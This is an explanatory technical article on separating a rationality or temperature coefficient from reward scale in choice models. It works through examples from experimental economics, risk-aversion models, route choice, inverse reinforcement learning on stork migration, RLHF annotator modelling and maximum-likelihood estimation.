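Experimental economists have long estimated a preference and a rationality coefficient together from money payoffs. In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) examined whether people who give money away in experiments are generous or confused. They gave 32 undergraduates 25 tokens in each of ten games. Students earned 5 cents for each token they kept. Each token they contributed paid them 2 or 4 cents and paid every other member of their group, which had two or four people, between 2 and 12 cents. Nobody learned what the others had done, and a die roll decided which game counted for payment.

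A purely selfish student should contribute nothing, because every token given away costs the student 1 or 3 cents. In the model, the reward is the student's own earnings plus α times the others' earnings. Each of the 26 possible contributions has a probability proportional to exp(reward/τ), where τ = 1/β. The student's own earnings have a weight of one, so τ is in cents.

The design varies the cost of giving independently of its benefit, so a rough calculation can separate α from β. In groups of four where each other member gets 2 cents per token, raising the cost of giving from 1 cent to 3 cents per token cut the average contribution from 10.7 to 4.9 tokens, or 2.9 tokens for each added cent. With the cost at 1 cent, raising the benefit to each of the three other members from 2 to 6 cents, a total increase of 12 cents, raised the average from 10.7 to 14.3 tokens, or 0.3 tokens for each added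 cent. A cent for someone else therefore had about a tenth of the effect of a cent for oneself, so α is about 0.1. The effect of cost also gives β. When choices are nearly uniform over 0 to 25 tokens, one more cent of reward per token adds about 56β tokens to the average, so β is roughly 2.9/56 = 0.052 with reward measured in cents.

The maximum-likelihood estimates from all ten games are close to these figures:

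| Model of the reward | Preference estimate (standard error) | τ (standard error) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings plus α × others' earnings | α = 0.10 (0.01) | 19 (3) cents | −1011.3 |
| Own earnings plus a fixed pleasure per token given | 0.11 (0.02) | 26 (6) cents | −1020.2 |
| Logarithms of own and others' earnings | 0.13 (0.03) | 0.12 (0.02), in log units | −1010.6 |

In the first row, a student would give up 10 cents for another person to receive a dollar, and β is 5.3 per dollar (1/19 per penny), with a standard error of about 0.8 per dollar. Both numbers are well away from zero, so the students were generous and noisy. In the second model, students enjoy giving but don't care how much it helps. This model fits worse and has a higher τ, as expected when a model treats a real influence on choices as noise, although the difference in τ is within sampling error. Measuring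 part of the reward in money fixes the unit of β, but the estimate still depends on whether the rest of the reward is right.

### When the value of money is curved

The third model fits about as well as the first, but its τ is 0.12 instead of 19 because it uses the logarithm of earnings, which changes the units of τ. It also means that an extra cent matters less to someone who already has more. For a student who earns $1.25, the amount from keeping every token, one more cent of their own changes the log-odds by about 0.058, close to the 0.053 in the first model, which is linear. At $2.50, the effect is half as large in the third model but still 0.053 in the first.

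A smaller example isolates the problem. A person chooses between sure payments of $10 and $9 and takes the larger one 76.9% of the time. Three assumptions about the utility of money fit this equally well:

| Utility of m dollars | β that fits | Takes $10 over $9 | Takes $40 over $39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 1.2 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| √m | 7.4 | 76.9% | 64.3% |
| log m | 11.4 | 76.9% | 57.2% |

With more curvature, the difference in utility between $9 and $10 is smaller, and the fitted β is larger to compensate. The fits therefore differ much less in the effect of one more dollar at $10, where the coefficients are 1.20, 1.17 and 1.14, than they do in β. Payments of around $10 give a good estimate of β per dollar near $10, but using that estimate at $40 requires an assumption about curvature.

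*The case of muddled units in temporal discounting* warns that comparing two parameters with different units is meaningless, and that the mismatch also creates an artificial correlation between parameters. Suppose Ann has linear utility and β = 1.2, and Ben has square-root utility and β = 1.0, with money measured in dollars. Ann looks more rational. If money is measured in cents instead, Ann's β falls by a factor of 100 to 0.012 and Ben's by a factor of 10 to 0.1, so Ben looks more rational, although neither has changed. Dividing every payment by a reference amount, such as $10, before applying the utility exponent removes the dependence on the currency unit, and β then describes sensitivity around that amount.

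Asking about both $10 and $40 seems to reveal the curvature, but only if β is the same for both questions. With square-root utility, the log-odds of a over b are

β(√a − √b) = [β/(√a + √b)] (a − b)

The right-hand side is linear utility with a coefficient that falls as the amounts grow. We cannot distinguish it from the left-hand side using any set of choices between sure payments.

Noise that grows with the stakes is a realistic possibility, at least for time. Models of route choice often measure the reward in minutes. Smits, Pel and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets*, compared the average and the spread of the travel times that people reported in Dutch household surveys. Over 686 pairs of places and 38,106 trips, the standard deviation rose in proportion to the average. A smaller study of commuters between The Hague and Delft,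 who predicted the time of their next trip, gave the same pattern. (Some of the spread in the surveys comes from traffic and from pooling different households, as the paper acknowledges.)

Suppose a traveller misjudges a short trip by about 2 minutes and a long one by about 10. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.28/β, as shown earlier, so β is 0.64 per minute on the short trip and 0.13 on the long one. The traveller then picks a route that is 5 minutes faster 96% of the time on the short trip and 65% on the long one. A single β per minute would not capture this difference. One alternative makes choices depend on the ratio of travel times, which amounts to using the logarithm of time as the reward. Smits and colleagues consider this too extreme as well, since it treats 10 minutes against 20 the same as 100 against 200. They propose models that first remove the stretch of road the routes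 share.

### Why gambles only partly solve the problem

Gambles can in principle separate the curvature of utility from β, because curvature changes which option is better, while β changes only how reliably the person picks it. Someone with linear utility prefers a 50% chance of $50 to a sure $20, and someone with square-root utility prefers the $20. If a person usually takes the sure amount, linear utility can't explain their choices at any value of β.

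In practice, β and the risk-aversion parameter still interfere with each other. Apesteguia and Ballester (2014), in *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion*, examine a common utility function, u(x) = (1 − e^(−rx))/r, where a higher r means more risk aversion. One of their examples compares a sure $2 with a gamble that pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $21 with probability 0.1. With β fixed at 2, the chance of taking the gamble falls as r rises to about 0.32, then climbs back towards 50% as r increases further, so the model implies that an infinitely risk-averse person would choose at random.

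This happens because raising r brings the utilities closer together while the noise stays the same size. The utility of $21 is 21 when r is zero, 3.1 when r is 0.32 and only 1.0 when r is 1. A person who takes the gamble 40% of the time could therefore have an r of about 0.13 or about 1. If β is also unknown, r = 0.32 with β = 1.03 fits just as well. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, for this utility function and another standard one, every choice between a gamble and a sure amount within the gamble's range has a level of risk aversion beyond which the model predicts more gambling as risk aversion increases.

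The choice of formula can have a similar effect, even when it seems harmless. *Stochastically more risk averse* (Wilcox, 2008) compares two standard ways to write the same risk preferences, x^(1−ρ) and x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where ρ is another measure of risk aversion. The two differ by a factor of 1/(1−ρ), so at ρ = 0.9, two analysts who fit different versions to the same data would report values of β that differ tenfold. If they instead assumed one β for everybody, they would be making different assumptions about how carefulness varies with risk aversion.

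In *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020) used simulations to study models that turn options into subjective values and then apply a noisy choice rule. The models included cumulative prospect theory, a leading model of risky choice, and models of categorization and memory. In all of them, the parameters of the value function were strongly correlated with those of the choice rule. These correlations made the estimates less accurate and made it harder to detect differences between groups or links between a parameter and an outside measurement. For example, a researcher who compares β between patients and healthy volunteers could miss a real difference.

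### Changing where the noise enters

Most proposed remedies change the noise and keep the utility function. One is to measure each gamble by its certainty equivalent, the sure amount the person considers just as good, and to apply β to the difference in certainty equivalents. The noise is then in dollars again. The gamble above has a certainty equivalent of $1.75 at r = 0.13 and $1.11 at r = 1. With β = 2 per dollar, these two people would take it 38% and 14% of the time, whereas the earlier formula gave 40% for both. Apesteguia and Ballester show that this always works when one option is a sure amount, but that the problem can return when both are gambles.

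They recommend random preference models instead, in which a person's risk aversion varies from one choice to the next and they always pick the best option for its current value. In these models, the more risk-averse a person is, the less often they take the riskier gamble. But the models have no Boltzmann β. They also imply that nobody ever takes the smaller of two sure payments, because people prefer more money at every level of risk aversion. They therefore could not explain any errors on the payment questions in the electricity example.

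Wilcox keeps the Boltzmann form but divides the difference in expected utility by the range between the utilities of the best and worst outcomes on offer. In the example with the $21 prize, the utility of the sure $2 exceeds the gamble's expected utility by 3% of this range at r = 0.13 and by 53% at r = 1, so the more cautious person is again less likely to gamble. On a well-known set of laboratory choices between gambles, this contextual model predicted better than models using plain utility differences or random preferences.

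Dividing by the range also cancels any rescaling of utility, so the contextual model needs no anchor. But its coefficient measures sensitivity relative to each menu rather than to dollars. For two sure payments, the difference in utility equals the range, so the model gives the same error rate whether the payments differ by one cent or a thousand dollars. The model is therefore better suited to the gambles Wilcox designed it for than to pricing.

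Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found that two changes to the noise reduced the correlations in their simulations: letting the preference parameters vary at random, and adding a constant error rate (a fixed chance of a random choice whatever the stakes).

Assuming the wrong kind of noise can also bias the estimates, however. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* simulated people whose distortion of probabilities varied from choice to choice, then fitted a model that allowed only response noise. The fitted distortion parameter was too low at every true value tested, so people with no distortion on average appeared to overweight small probabilities. Models with the right kind of noise recovered the true values. An analyst who wants both β and a preference parameter from money choices should therefore check whether the estimates hold under different noise assumptions.

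## What can be estimated when tasks share a coefficient or people share a reward?

Many tasks contain no price or other known quantity that would fix the scale of the reward. If a researcher has choices from several tasks that share the same β, or from several people who share the same reward, a known quantity for one task or person can fix the scale for the others.

### The algebra of sharing

Suppose the driver with scaled route weights of (1.2, 0.9) also chooses between lunches that differ in flavour and speed, and these choices give scaled weights of (1.8, 2.4). The route weights have length 1.5 and the lunch weights have length 3.0.

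If one β governs both tasks, then u₁ = βθ₁ for routes and u₂ = βθ₂ for lunches. Dividing the lengths removes β:

‖u₂‖ / ‖u₁‖ = ‖θ₂‖ / ‖θ₁‖ = 2

So lunch matters twice as much to the driver as the route does. β is still unknown, but an anchor in either task determines it. If the first route feature is money, β is 1.2 per dollar. Dividing the lunch weights by 1.2 then gives a value of $1.50 for a unit of flavour and $2.00 for a unit of speed, even though no lunch had a price.

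Alternatively, the two rewards may be equally large, and the driver may have chosen lunches twice as consistently. In that case β is 2.4 per dollar for lunches, and the same choices value flavour at 75 cents and speed at $1.00. In general the choices determine only a product of two ratios:

(β₂ / β₁) × (‖θ₂‖ / ‖θ₁‖) = 2

Choices therefore cannot show whether two tasks share a β while the reward sizes are free, because a difference in β cannot be distinguished from a difference in reward size. The researcher can test the assumption by putting an anchor in both tasks. If the lunches also have prices, each task yields its own β per dollar, and the two values should agree if β is shared.

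Now suppose several people share one reward, so person p has scaled weights u_p = β_p θ. The ratios between the lengths of these weight vectors equal the ratios between the people's coefficients. The second driver from the worked example has u = (0.4, 0.3), which is a third as long as the first driver's, so the second driver's β is a third of the first's. Fixing any one person's β, or the length of θ, determines everyone's β. Unlike a shared β, a shared reward can be tested against people's choices, because it implies that everyone's scaled weights point in the same direction. The two drivers' weights do, although, as before, the second driver may simply care less rather than have a lower β.

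If everyone has their own β and their own reward, each person's pair can be rescaled separately. Ten people therefore have ten unknown scales, and fixing them takes ten anchors. The electricity planner's payment questions gave each household its own anchor.

A richer design has several people perform several tasks, with one β per person and one reward per task. The scaled weights of person p in task t then have length β_p‖θ_t‖. For example:

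| | Routes | Lunches |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Passenger | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Both rows double from left to right, as this model requires. If the passenger's lunch weights had length 0.5, no choice of coefficients and reward sizes would fit. But the design cannot show that each person's β is the same in both tasks, because both rows would also double if everyone were twice as consistent about lunch.

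### Relative scale across data sets

Researchers in marketing and transport have long estimated ratios of β, which they call relative scale factors. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned that two data sets reflecting the same preferences will produce coefficients of different sizes if their error variances differ. They proposed a test that separates a difference in scale from a difference in preferences. Davis, Burton and Kragt note that analysts can fit a heteroscedastic conditional logit when groups share preferences and differ only in error variance. This is the Boltzmann choice model with a β for each group.

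Bradley and Daly, in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, applied the idea within single surveys. They fixed the scale of one subset of answers at 1, then estimated the scale of every other subset together with the shared weights. (If the subsets shared only one weight, the ratio of its two fitted values would give the relative scale with nothing left to check. Two or more shared weights allow a check.)

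Bradley and Daly analysed a survey in which 234 Dutch travellers each made about 13 choices between train services. With the scale of the second answer set to 1, the scale fell to about 0.6 by the tenth and eleventh answers and to 0.24 from the fifteenth onwards, which they attribute to fatigue. The first question, a warm-up in which one service was clearly better, had a scale of 3.4. This supports the earlier worry that the electricity planner's easy payment questions would overstate β.

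Accounting for fatigue barely changed the relative weights. The implied value of an hour of travel time was 11.60 guilders when the model ignored fatigue and 11.56 when it included a scale for each answer position. Bradley and Daly then let every weight differ by position, which tests whether the answers share a reward. This added 45 parameters and raised the log-likelihood by 33 units. They judged the improvement not significant, but the usual likelihood-ratio test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the evidence for a shared reward is weaker than they suggest.

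The assumption failed badly in their other survey, in which about 300 Stockholm bus commuters ranked sets of nine options. The analysis treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. By the eighth choice, the scale had fallen to between 0.19 and 0.24 of its value for the first. But giving each rank its own weights, which added 30 to 42 parameters, improved the log-likelihood by a further 108 to 180 units. Commuters seem to have weighed the features differently near the bottom of the ranking, so the fitted scale factors are not pure ratios of β.

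Ignoring the differences in scale also distorted the pooled weights. In one ranking experiment, avoiding a change of bus appeared to matter about as much as a 20% cut in travel time, but with separate scales it mattered 2.3 times as much. As a control, Bradley and Daly simulated answers with constant noise, and none of the estimated scale factors differed significantly from 1.

The nested logit model, which groups similar options into nests (bus and train may form a public-transport nest beside the car), needs the same normalization. Each nest has its own scale, and so does the choice among nests. *Nested logit* (Hess, 2026) shows that the scale ambiguity affects all these scales together, so the analyst must fix exactly one, however many levels of nesting there are. Fixing the scale at the top or in one of the lowest nests gives the same model in different units. Fixing the scale of a nest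 with only one option does not resolve the ambiguity, because that scale cancels out of the probabilities.

### When both the coefficient and the tastes vary

Economists have also tried to let both β and the reward weights vary randomly from person to person. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010), an influential attempt, combines random tastes with a random multiplier on all of a person's weights. Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the model cannot separate the two kinds of variation. The data determine only the distribution of the product β_pθ_p across people, and many pairs of distributions for β_p and θ_p give the same distribution of the product.

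They demonstrated this on 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between routes with different travel times and costs. When tastes followed a normal distribution, adding a random β raised the log-likelihood by 307 units for one extra parameter. This improvement may have come from the shape of the distribution of scaled weights, which changes when a normal variable is multiplied by a lognormal one (a variable whose logarithm is normal). An analyst could easily mistake it for proof that some people choose more carefully than others.

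Hess and Rose therefore repeated the comparison with lognormal tastes. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so a random β no longer changes the shape of the distribution.

| Model with lognormal tastes | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Time and cost weights independent, β fixed | 4 | −9462.8 |
| Time and cost weights independent, β random | 5 | −9326.5 |
| Time and cost weights correlated, β fixed | 5 | −9326.7 |
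| Time and cost weights correlated, β random | 6 | −9323.9 |

The two five-parameter models are the same model written in two ways. In one, people differ greatly in β, while in the other, everyone has the same β and people who care more about time also tend to care more about cost. The small gap in fit between them comes from simulation error. The six-parameter model has more parameters than the data can determine.

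Hess and Rose do not object to tying β to something the researcher has measured, such as the characteristics of the respondent or the question. Bradley and Daly, for example, tie it to answer order. But Hess and Rose warn that even then the fitted scale may absorb differences in taste.

### TRAIL-IRL

*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) applies the crossed design to sequential behaviour when the demonstrators' groups are unknown. An earlier method, IRLEED, estimates a coefficient for each demonstrator whose identity is known. *TRAIL-IRL* uses K reward classes that share the same H temperatures, where τ = 1/β. Each trajectory comes from one of the K × H combinations and stays in it throughout. The demonstrators follow the entropy-regularized model, which has both the scale ambiguity and the freedom to shape the reward.

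Zhu and colleagues remove the shaping freedom by centring. For each state s, they choose positive weights w_s(a) over the actions, which sum to one, and require the weighted average reward to be zero:

Σ w_s(a) f(s, a) = 0 for every state s

Any reward f can be put in this form without changing behaviour. Let f̄(s) be the average reward in state s, and let P̄ be the matrix of transition probabilities, both averaged over actions with the weights w. Solve

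(I − γP̄) h = f̄

and replace f(s, a) with f(s, a) − h(s) + γE[h(s′)]. This is potential shaping with h as the potential, so the choices stay the same at every temperature. Averaging the new reward over actions gives f̄ − h + γP̄h, which is zero by construction. Because γ is below one, the equation has exactly one solution, so of all the rewards that differ by shaping, exactly one is centred.

Normalization then sets the size. With further positive weights η(s) over states, also summing to one, it requires

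Σ η(s) w_s(a) f(s, a)² = 1

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Dividing the centred reward and its temperature by the reward's length achieves this. The one exception is uniformly random behaviour, whose centred reward is zero and so has no length to divide by.

When both conditions hold, a demonstrator's choice probabilities determine f and τ. Zhu and colleagues prove that two centred rewards that produce the same behaviour must have the same ratio of reward to temperature. If both rewards also have length one, then the rewards are equal and so are the temperatures. The value of τ still depends on the weights w and η, which are a convention.

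#### What the theorem requires

The main theorem states that the distribution of trajectories determines the number of reward classes and temperatures, their values and the share of trajectories in each combination, apart from the order of the labels. It has several conditions:

- The transition probabilities, discount factor, starting distribution and features are known.
- Every state is reachable from every other.
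- The features are centred, uncorrelated and scaled to equal size under the chosen weights.
- The rewards are all different, the temperatures are all different, and every combination has some trajectories.

Long trajectories are needed because a single action from a mixed population shows only the average behaviour. Over a long trajectory, the frequency of each action in each state settles at a value specific to the demonstrator's combination of reward and temperature. Those frequencies give the choice probabilities, which give the reward and temperature. For models with K rewards, H temperatures and |S| states, trajectories of at least 2KH|S| − 1 steps are long enough, though shorter ones may also work.

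#### Fitting the model

The algorithm is a form of expectation–maximization, which alternates between guessing the hidden groups and updating the parameters. In each round it

1. computes the probability that each trajectory belongs to each combination, given the current parameters;
2. sets the share of each combination to the average of these probabilities;
3. moves each reward in the direction that raises the expected log-likelihood, then rescales it to length one;
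4. searches a grid of values for each temperature.

The algorithm keeps a new reward or temperature only if it fits at least as well as the old one, so the likelihood never falls. It can still stop at a local maximum, so Zhu and colleagues run it from many starting points, built around a single reward and temperature that they fit to the pooled action frequencies. They choose K and H with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores models on fit, with a penalty for extra parameters.

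#### Simulation results

The simulations used a grid of 80 cells and nine actions, with 50 repetitions of each experiment. With two rewards and temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5, longer trajectories improved the reward and temperature estimates and the assignment of trajectories to groups. With only ten actions per trajectory, adding more trajectories improved the reward estimates but barely improved the assignment, since ten actions give little evidence of which group a trajectory belongs to.

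Zhu and colleagues also compared the crossed model with a mixture that has the same number of components but a single shared temperature. The results below are for trajectories of 1,000 steps.

| True model | Median advantage of crossed model (log-likelihood per action) | BIC chose the true K and H |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rewards × 2 temperatures | 0.0022 | 50 of 50 |
| 2 rewards × 3 temperatures | 0.0012 | 49 of 50 |
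| 2 rewards × 4 temperatures | 0.0009 | not tested |
| 3 rewards × 2 temperatures | 0.0021 | 45 of 50 |

These advantages are small per action, but in the first row they add up to about 2.2 units of log-likelihood over a trajectory.

They also prove that, with long enough trajectories, a common-temperature mixture cannot match a crossed model with two or more temperatures. This result depends on normalizing every reward to length one. With a shared temperature, the scaled weights then have the same length in every component, whereas in a crossed model they have several lengths. If the rewards could differ in size, a common-temperature mixture could match the crossed model exactly by giving each combination of reward and temperature its own reward f/τ. It would need more parameters, so the crossed model might still have the better BIC. But the simulations do not show that we can tell from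 choices whether demonstrators differ in temperature or in how much they care.

#### White storks

The application uses GPS records of the autumn migration of 79 white storks tagged in south-west Germany. Each trajectory follows one bird from August to October of one year, which gives 140 trajectories and 10,343 daily moves. The map has 7,893 cells, each 20 km across, and each day a bird either stays in its cell or moves in one of eight directions. The reward depends on the bird's location and on whether it stays or moves.

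The model with the best BIC had four reward classes and three temperatures, 0.54, 0.80 and 1.05. With four reward classes and only one temperature, BIC was 198 points worse. The number of reward classes is much less certain, since a model with three classes and three temperatures came within 1.75 points of the best one.

| Reward class | Typical behaviour | Bird-years at low, medium and high τ |
|---|---|---|
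| 1 | Direct flight to the south-west | 17, 4, 2 |
| 2 | South-west with more stops | 0, 5, 40 |
| 3 | Remains in the north | 7, 44, 15 |
| 4 | Migrates further south | 0, 0, 6 |

Birds in class 1 tended to be young (average age 0.17 years), and those in class 3 tended to be older (average 2.4 years). The probability of belonging to class 3 rose by 10.8 percentage points with each extra year of age (95% interval 5.3 to 16.3). This agrees with earlier evidence that adult storks outcompete young ones for food at landfills, which may let the adults stay.

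At higher temperatures the birds' directions were less consistent, as the model predicts. The birds also tended to fly further ahead of others in their class. Zhu and colleagues connect this with earlier observations that storks at the front of a flock circle irregularly while searching for rising air, and that followers use these movements as cues. If so, a high temperature partly reflects useful exploration that the reward leaves out, and calling it a lack of rationality would be misleading.

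The theorem offers little support for these estimates. Its sufficient length for this model is 189,431 steps, but the average bird-year has only 74. It also requires all twelve combinations to occur, and three of them have almost no birds.

Separating reward from temperature is a further problem. A crossed model needs only one fixed scale, because the shared list of temperatures would determine the relative sizes of the rewards. Setting all four rewards to length one adds three assumptions, which together mean that the birds in every class have equally strong preferences. For example, all six bird-years in class 4 have the highest temperature, but the same movements would follow if these birds chose as consistently as the others and had weaker preferences.

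### Annotators and groups in language-model training

The companies that train language models collect comparisons from many annotators. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the standard likelihood without a β, which implicitly gives every annotator the same one. Giving each annotator p a coefficient while keeping one reward r makes the log-odds of answer A over answer B

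β_p (r_A − r_B)

When several annotators share one reward, the ratios of their β_p are identifiable if they judge overlapping material or if the reward model links the different prompts they see. Fixing the overall scale requires one more condition, such as setting one annotator's β to 1 or the average of log β_p to zero.

The risky assumption is that annotators share a reward. An annotator who consistently wants something different from the majority will agree with the shared reward about half the time, and the model will assign that person a β near zero. It then treats a real difference in preferences as random error and gives that person's answers almost no weight. Comparing the direction of each annotator's scaled weights, as Bradley and Daly did for each rank, can expose the mistake if each annotator has answered enough questions.

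Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, allow for such disagreement by letting both the reward and the temperature depend on a value group, which collects annotations that appeal to similar values. The model adds a learned vector for the group to its representation of the text, and a neural network turns the sum into a reward. The probability of preferring A is then

σ( [r(A, group) − r(B, group)] / τ_group )

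where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If an annotation belongs to several groups, the model averages their vectors and their temperatures.

The training objective, which consists of the prediction loss and a penalty on the size of the group vectors, does not fix the overall scale of the rewards and temperatures. Doubling the network's final layer doubles every reward, and if every temperature also doubles, the predictions and the penalty stay the same. The learned values therefore depend on where training starts and when it stops.

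The ratios between groups' temperatures are also hard to interpret. If the network were linear, the group vector would add the same amount to the rewards of A and B and cancel out, so the groups would share one reward and the ratios could be identified. With hidden layers, the group vector can stretch or shrink the gap between A and B. The model can then predict the same choices for a group with either a high temperature and large gaps or a low temperature and small gaps. The penalty may favour one of these solutions, but the annotators' choices do not show which is correct.

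This does not affect the predictions, because they depend only on the gap divided by the temperature. On HH-RLHF, a set of about 169,000 comparisons of chatbot replies, the model picked the preferred reply 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a model trained on majority labels and 63% for one with a separate output for each group. Its probabilities were also well calibrated. A line fitted to observed against predicted frequencies had an average slope of 1.00 across groups, where 1 is ideal. But good calibration is no evidence that a group with a high temperature is less careful. To compare carefulness, a researcher could require each group's rewards to have the same spread over a common set of replies. This would make the temperatures identifiable, but it assumes, as with the storks, that every group cares equally strongly.

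## How is the maximum-likelihood estimate computed, and when does it fail?

Every anchor described so far splits the scaled weights u into β and θ once u is known. In practice, a researcher has to estimate u from a limited number of choices, and any error in that estimate carries over into the estimate of β.

### The gradients and the flat ridge

Suppose the data are choices between pairs of options. Let x_n be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one in choice n, and let p_n = σ(u·x_n) be the probability the model gave to that choice. The log-likelihood L is the sum of log p_n, and its gradient in the scaled weights is

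g = Σ (1 − p_n) x_n

Each choice pulls u towards the features of the chosen option, and the pull is stronger the lower the probability the model assigned to that choice. For 100 of the driver's scenery questions, the pulls sum to 76.9 − 100σ(u₁), the observed number of scenic choices minus the predicted number.

Because u = βθ, the chain rule gives the other two gradients:

∇_θ L = βg and ∂L/∂β = θ·g

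Because of the scale ambiguity, the log-likelihood is flat along every curve on which βθ is constant, so its highest points form a ridge instead of a peak.

Gradient ascent still stops somewhere on the ridge, and the starting point determines where. If the steps are small and equally scaled for θ and β, ‖θ‖² − β² stays constant, because both squares grow at the rate 2βθ·g. In the driver example, with θ starting at (0.1, 0.1), β ends at 1.44 if it starts at 1 and at 3.04 if it starts at 3. Both estimates fit the data perfectly. Without an anchor, the reported β mostly reflects its initial value.

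### Fitting u first, or alternating

The simplest procedure has two steps:

1. Fit u by logistic regression on the feature contrasts, without an intercept.
2. Apply the anchor. With weights of length one, β = ‖û‖ and θ = û/β, where û is the fitted u.

Maximizing the log-likelihood over u is easy because the function is concave in u, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, note that there is at most one maximum if the inputs, here the contrasts, span the feature space. Each nonzero u corresponds to exactly one pair (β, θ) with θ of length one, so splitting the maximizer û into this pair gives the joint maximum-likelihood estimate. Normalized least squares follows the same two steps but estimates u by linear regression on estimated log-odds.

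The log-likelihood is not concave in β and θ together. The pairs β = 0.3, θ = (4, 3) and β = 3, θ = (0.4, 0.3) both fit the driver's choices perfectly. A concave function would be at least as high halfway between them, but the log-likelihood is lower there. At the halfway point, β = 1.65 and θ = (2.2, 1.65), the scaled weights are about three times too large, and the model predicts the scenic choice 97% of the time instead of 77%.

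The log-likelihood is concave in θ when β is fixed, and in β when θ is fixed, so the two can be updated in turn. But unless the scale of θ is constrained, alternating leaves β at its starting value. If β starts at 3, for example, the best θ is (0.4, 0.3), and the best β for that θ is 3 again. Rescaling θ to length one after its update fixes the problem, and the next update of β gives 1.5.

Alternation can also get stuck. If θ starts at (−0.8, −0.6), the opposite of the driver's tastes, the best non-negative β is zero. The gradient in θ is βg, which is then also zero, so the algorithm stops there and models the driver as choosing at random. Fitting u first avoids this. Alternation is more useful when several people share a reward, because their scaled weights must then point in the same direction and separate regressions would ignore that constraint.

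Fixing both β and the length of θ is a mistake, because it also fixes the length of u, which the data determine. Suppose an analyst sets β to 1 and requires the driver's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. The best fit is then about (0.62, 0.38), which makes scenery 1.65 times as important as quiet, instead of 1.33 times. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) imposes these restrictions in a model of sequential choices.

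### Sequential choices

Because the scale ambiguity also holds in the entropy-regularized model, a researcher can fit u with a standard IRL algorithm that sets β to 1, and split it afterwards. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual method. Each round computes the model's behaviour under the current weights, then moves the weights by

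g = (average feature totals in the demonstrations) − (feature totals the model expects)

*Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the same gradient and states that the log-likelihood is concave. This is exactly true when actions have deterministic results. Gleave and Toyer point out that when results are random, their derivation requires the observed transitions to match the true probabilities, which a finite sample may not do. The log-likelihood of a small sample may then not be concave. One remedy is to maximize the function whose gradient is g, which is always concave and approaches the log-likelihood as the amount of data grows.

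The optimal version, in which the demonstrator's Q-values assume perfect choices later on, is harder to fit because the Q-values have kinks at weights where the best plan changes, and the log-likelihood is not concave in general. Ratia and colleagues use a gradient that exists almost everywhere. They also tried a faster approximation that ignores changes in the best plan. It gave nearly the same solutions, as expected if small changes in the weights rarely change the plan.

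### How precise the estimate is

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of û. Logistic regression software computes it from the curvature of the log-likelihood. A small error in û changes its length only through the part that lies along θ, so with weights of length one

variance of β̂ ≈ θᵀΣθ

Suppose the driver makes 100 choices on each contrast. The variance of a fitted log-odds is 1/[100p(1 − p)], which is 0.056 for scenery and 0.049 for quiet. Then

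θᵀΣθ = 0.8² × 0.056 + 0.6² × 0.049 = 0.053

and the standard error of β̂ is 0.23. The estimate of 1.5 therefore has a 95% interval from about 1.05 to 1.95. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of β would take about 240 choices on each contrast. The direction of θ has a standard error of about 9 degrees.

When the chooser is more rational, the reward's direction is easier to learn but β is harder to learn. *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples* (Kuchelmeister and van de Geer, 2023) splits the logistic estimate into its length and its direction and bounds the error of each, assuming normally distributed features and Gaussian noise. The noise level is roughly 1/β, so with enough data, quadrupling β halves the bound on the error in direction. It multiplies the bound on the error in length by eight, which doubles that bound relative to β. The length is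 harder to estimate because a careful chooser makes mistakes only when two options are nearly equal, so only a few of the questions help determine how large β is.

Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, treat β as given and ask how many choices it takes to find the direction of d weights to within a distance ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the answer is

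- d/(β²ε²) if β is below 1
- d/(βε²) if β is between 1 and 1/ε
- d/ε if β is larger still.

Beyond 1/ε, the person is effectively perfect for this purpose, and more rationality doesn't help.

### Infinite estimates

If the driver takes the more scenic route in 9 of 10 questions, the fitted log-odds u₁ is ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If the driver takes it in all 10, the log-likelihood is 10 log σ(u₁), which keeps rising as u₁ grows, so the estimate is infinite. Software will usually return a large finite number that depends on its stopping rule.

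This would happen often in small studies. With log-odds of 1.2 and 0.9, asking ten questions on each contrast produces a perfect record on at least one contrast about 10% of the time. The direction also fails, because if the scenery answers are perfect and the quiet answers are not, the split gives θ = (1, 0), as if the driver did not care about quiet.

Statisticians call this separation. UCLA's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression* describes the complete form, where some combination of the inputs sorts every observation into the correct group. Chardon and colleagues give the general condition for inputs that span the feature space: the estimate is infinite if some nonzero weight vector gives the chosen option at least as high a score as the rejected one in every question.

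With many features, even random answers can meet this condition. Suppose a person flips a coin to answer each of 15 questions about 10 features. Cover's 1965 formula gives a 91% probability that some set of weights explains all 15 answers perfectly, so a person whose true β is zero will probably get an infinite estimate. *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017) finds that in large problems with no signal, the estimate is infinite if there are fewer than two observations per feature. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) proves that a sharp boundary also exists when the answers depend on the features. The stronger the dependence, the more observations per feature are needed for a finite estimate.

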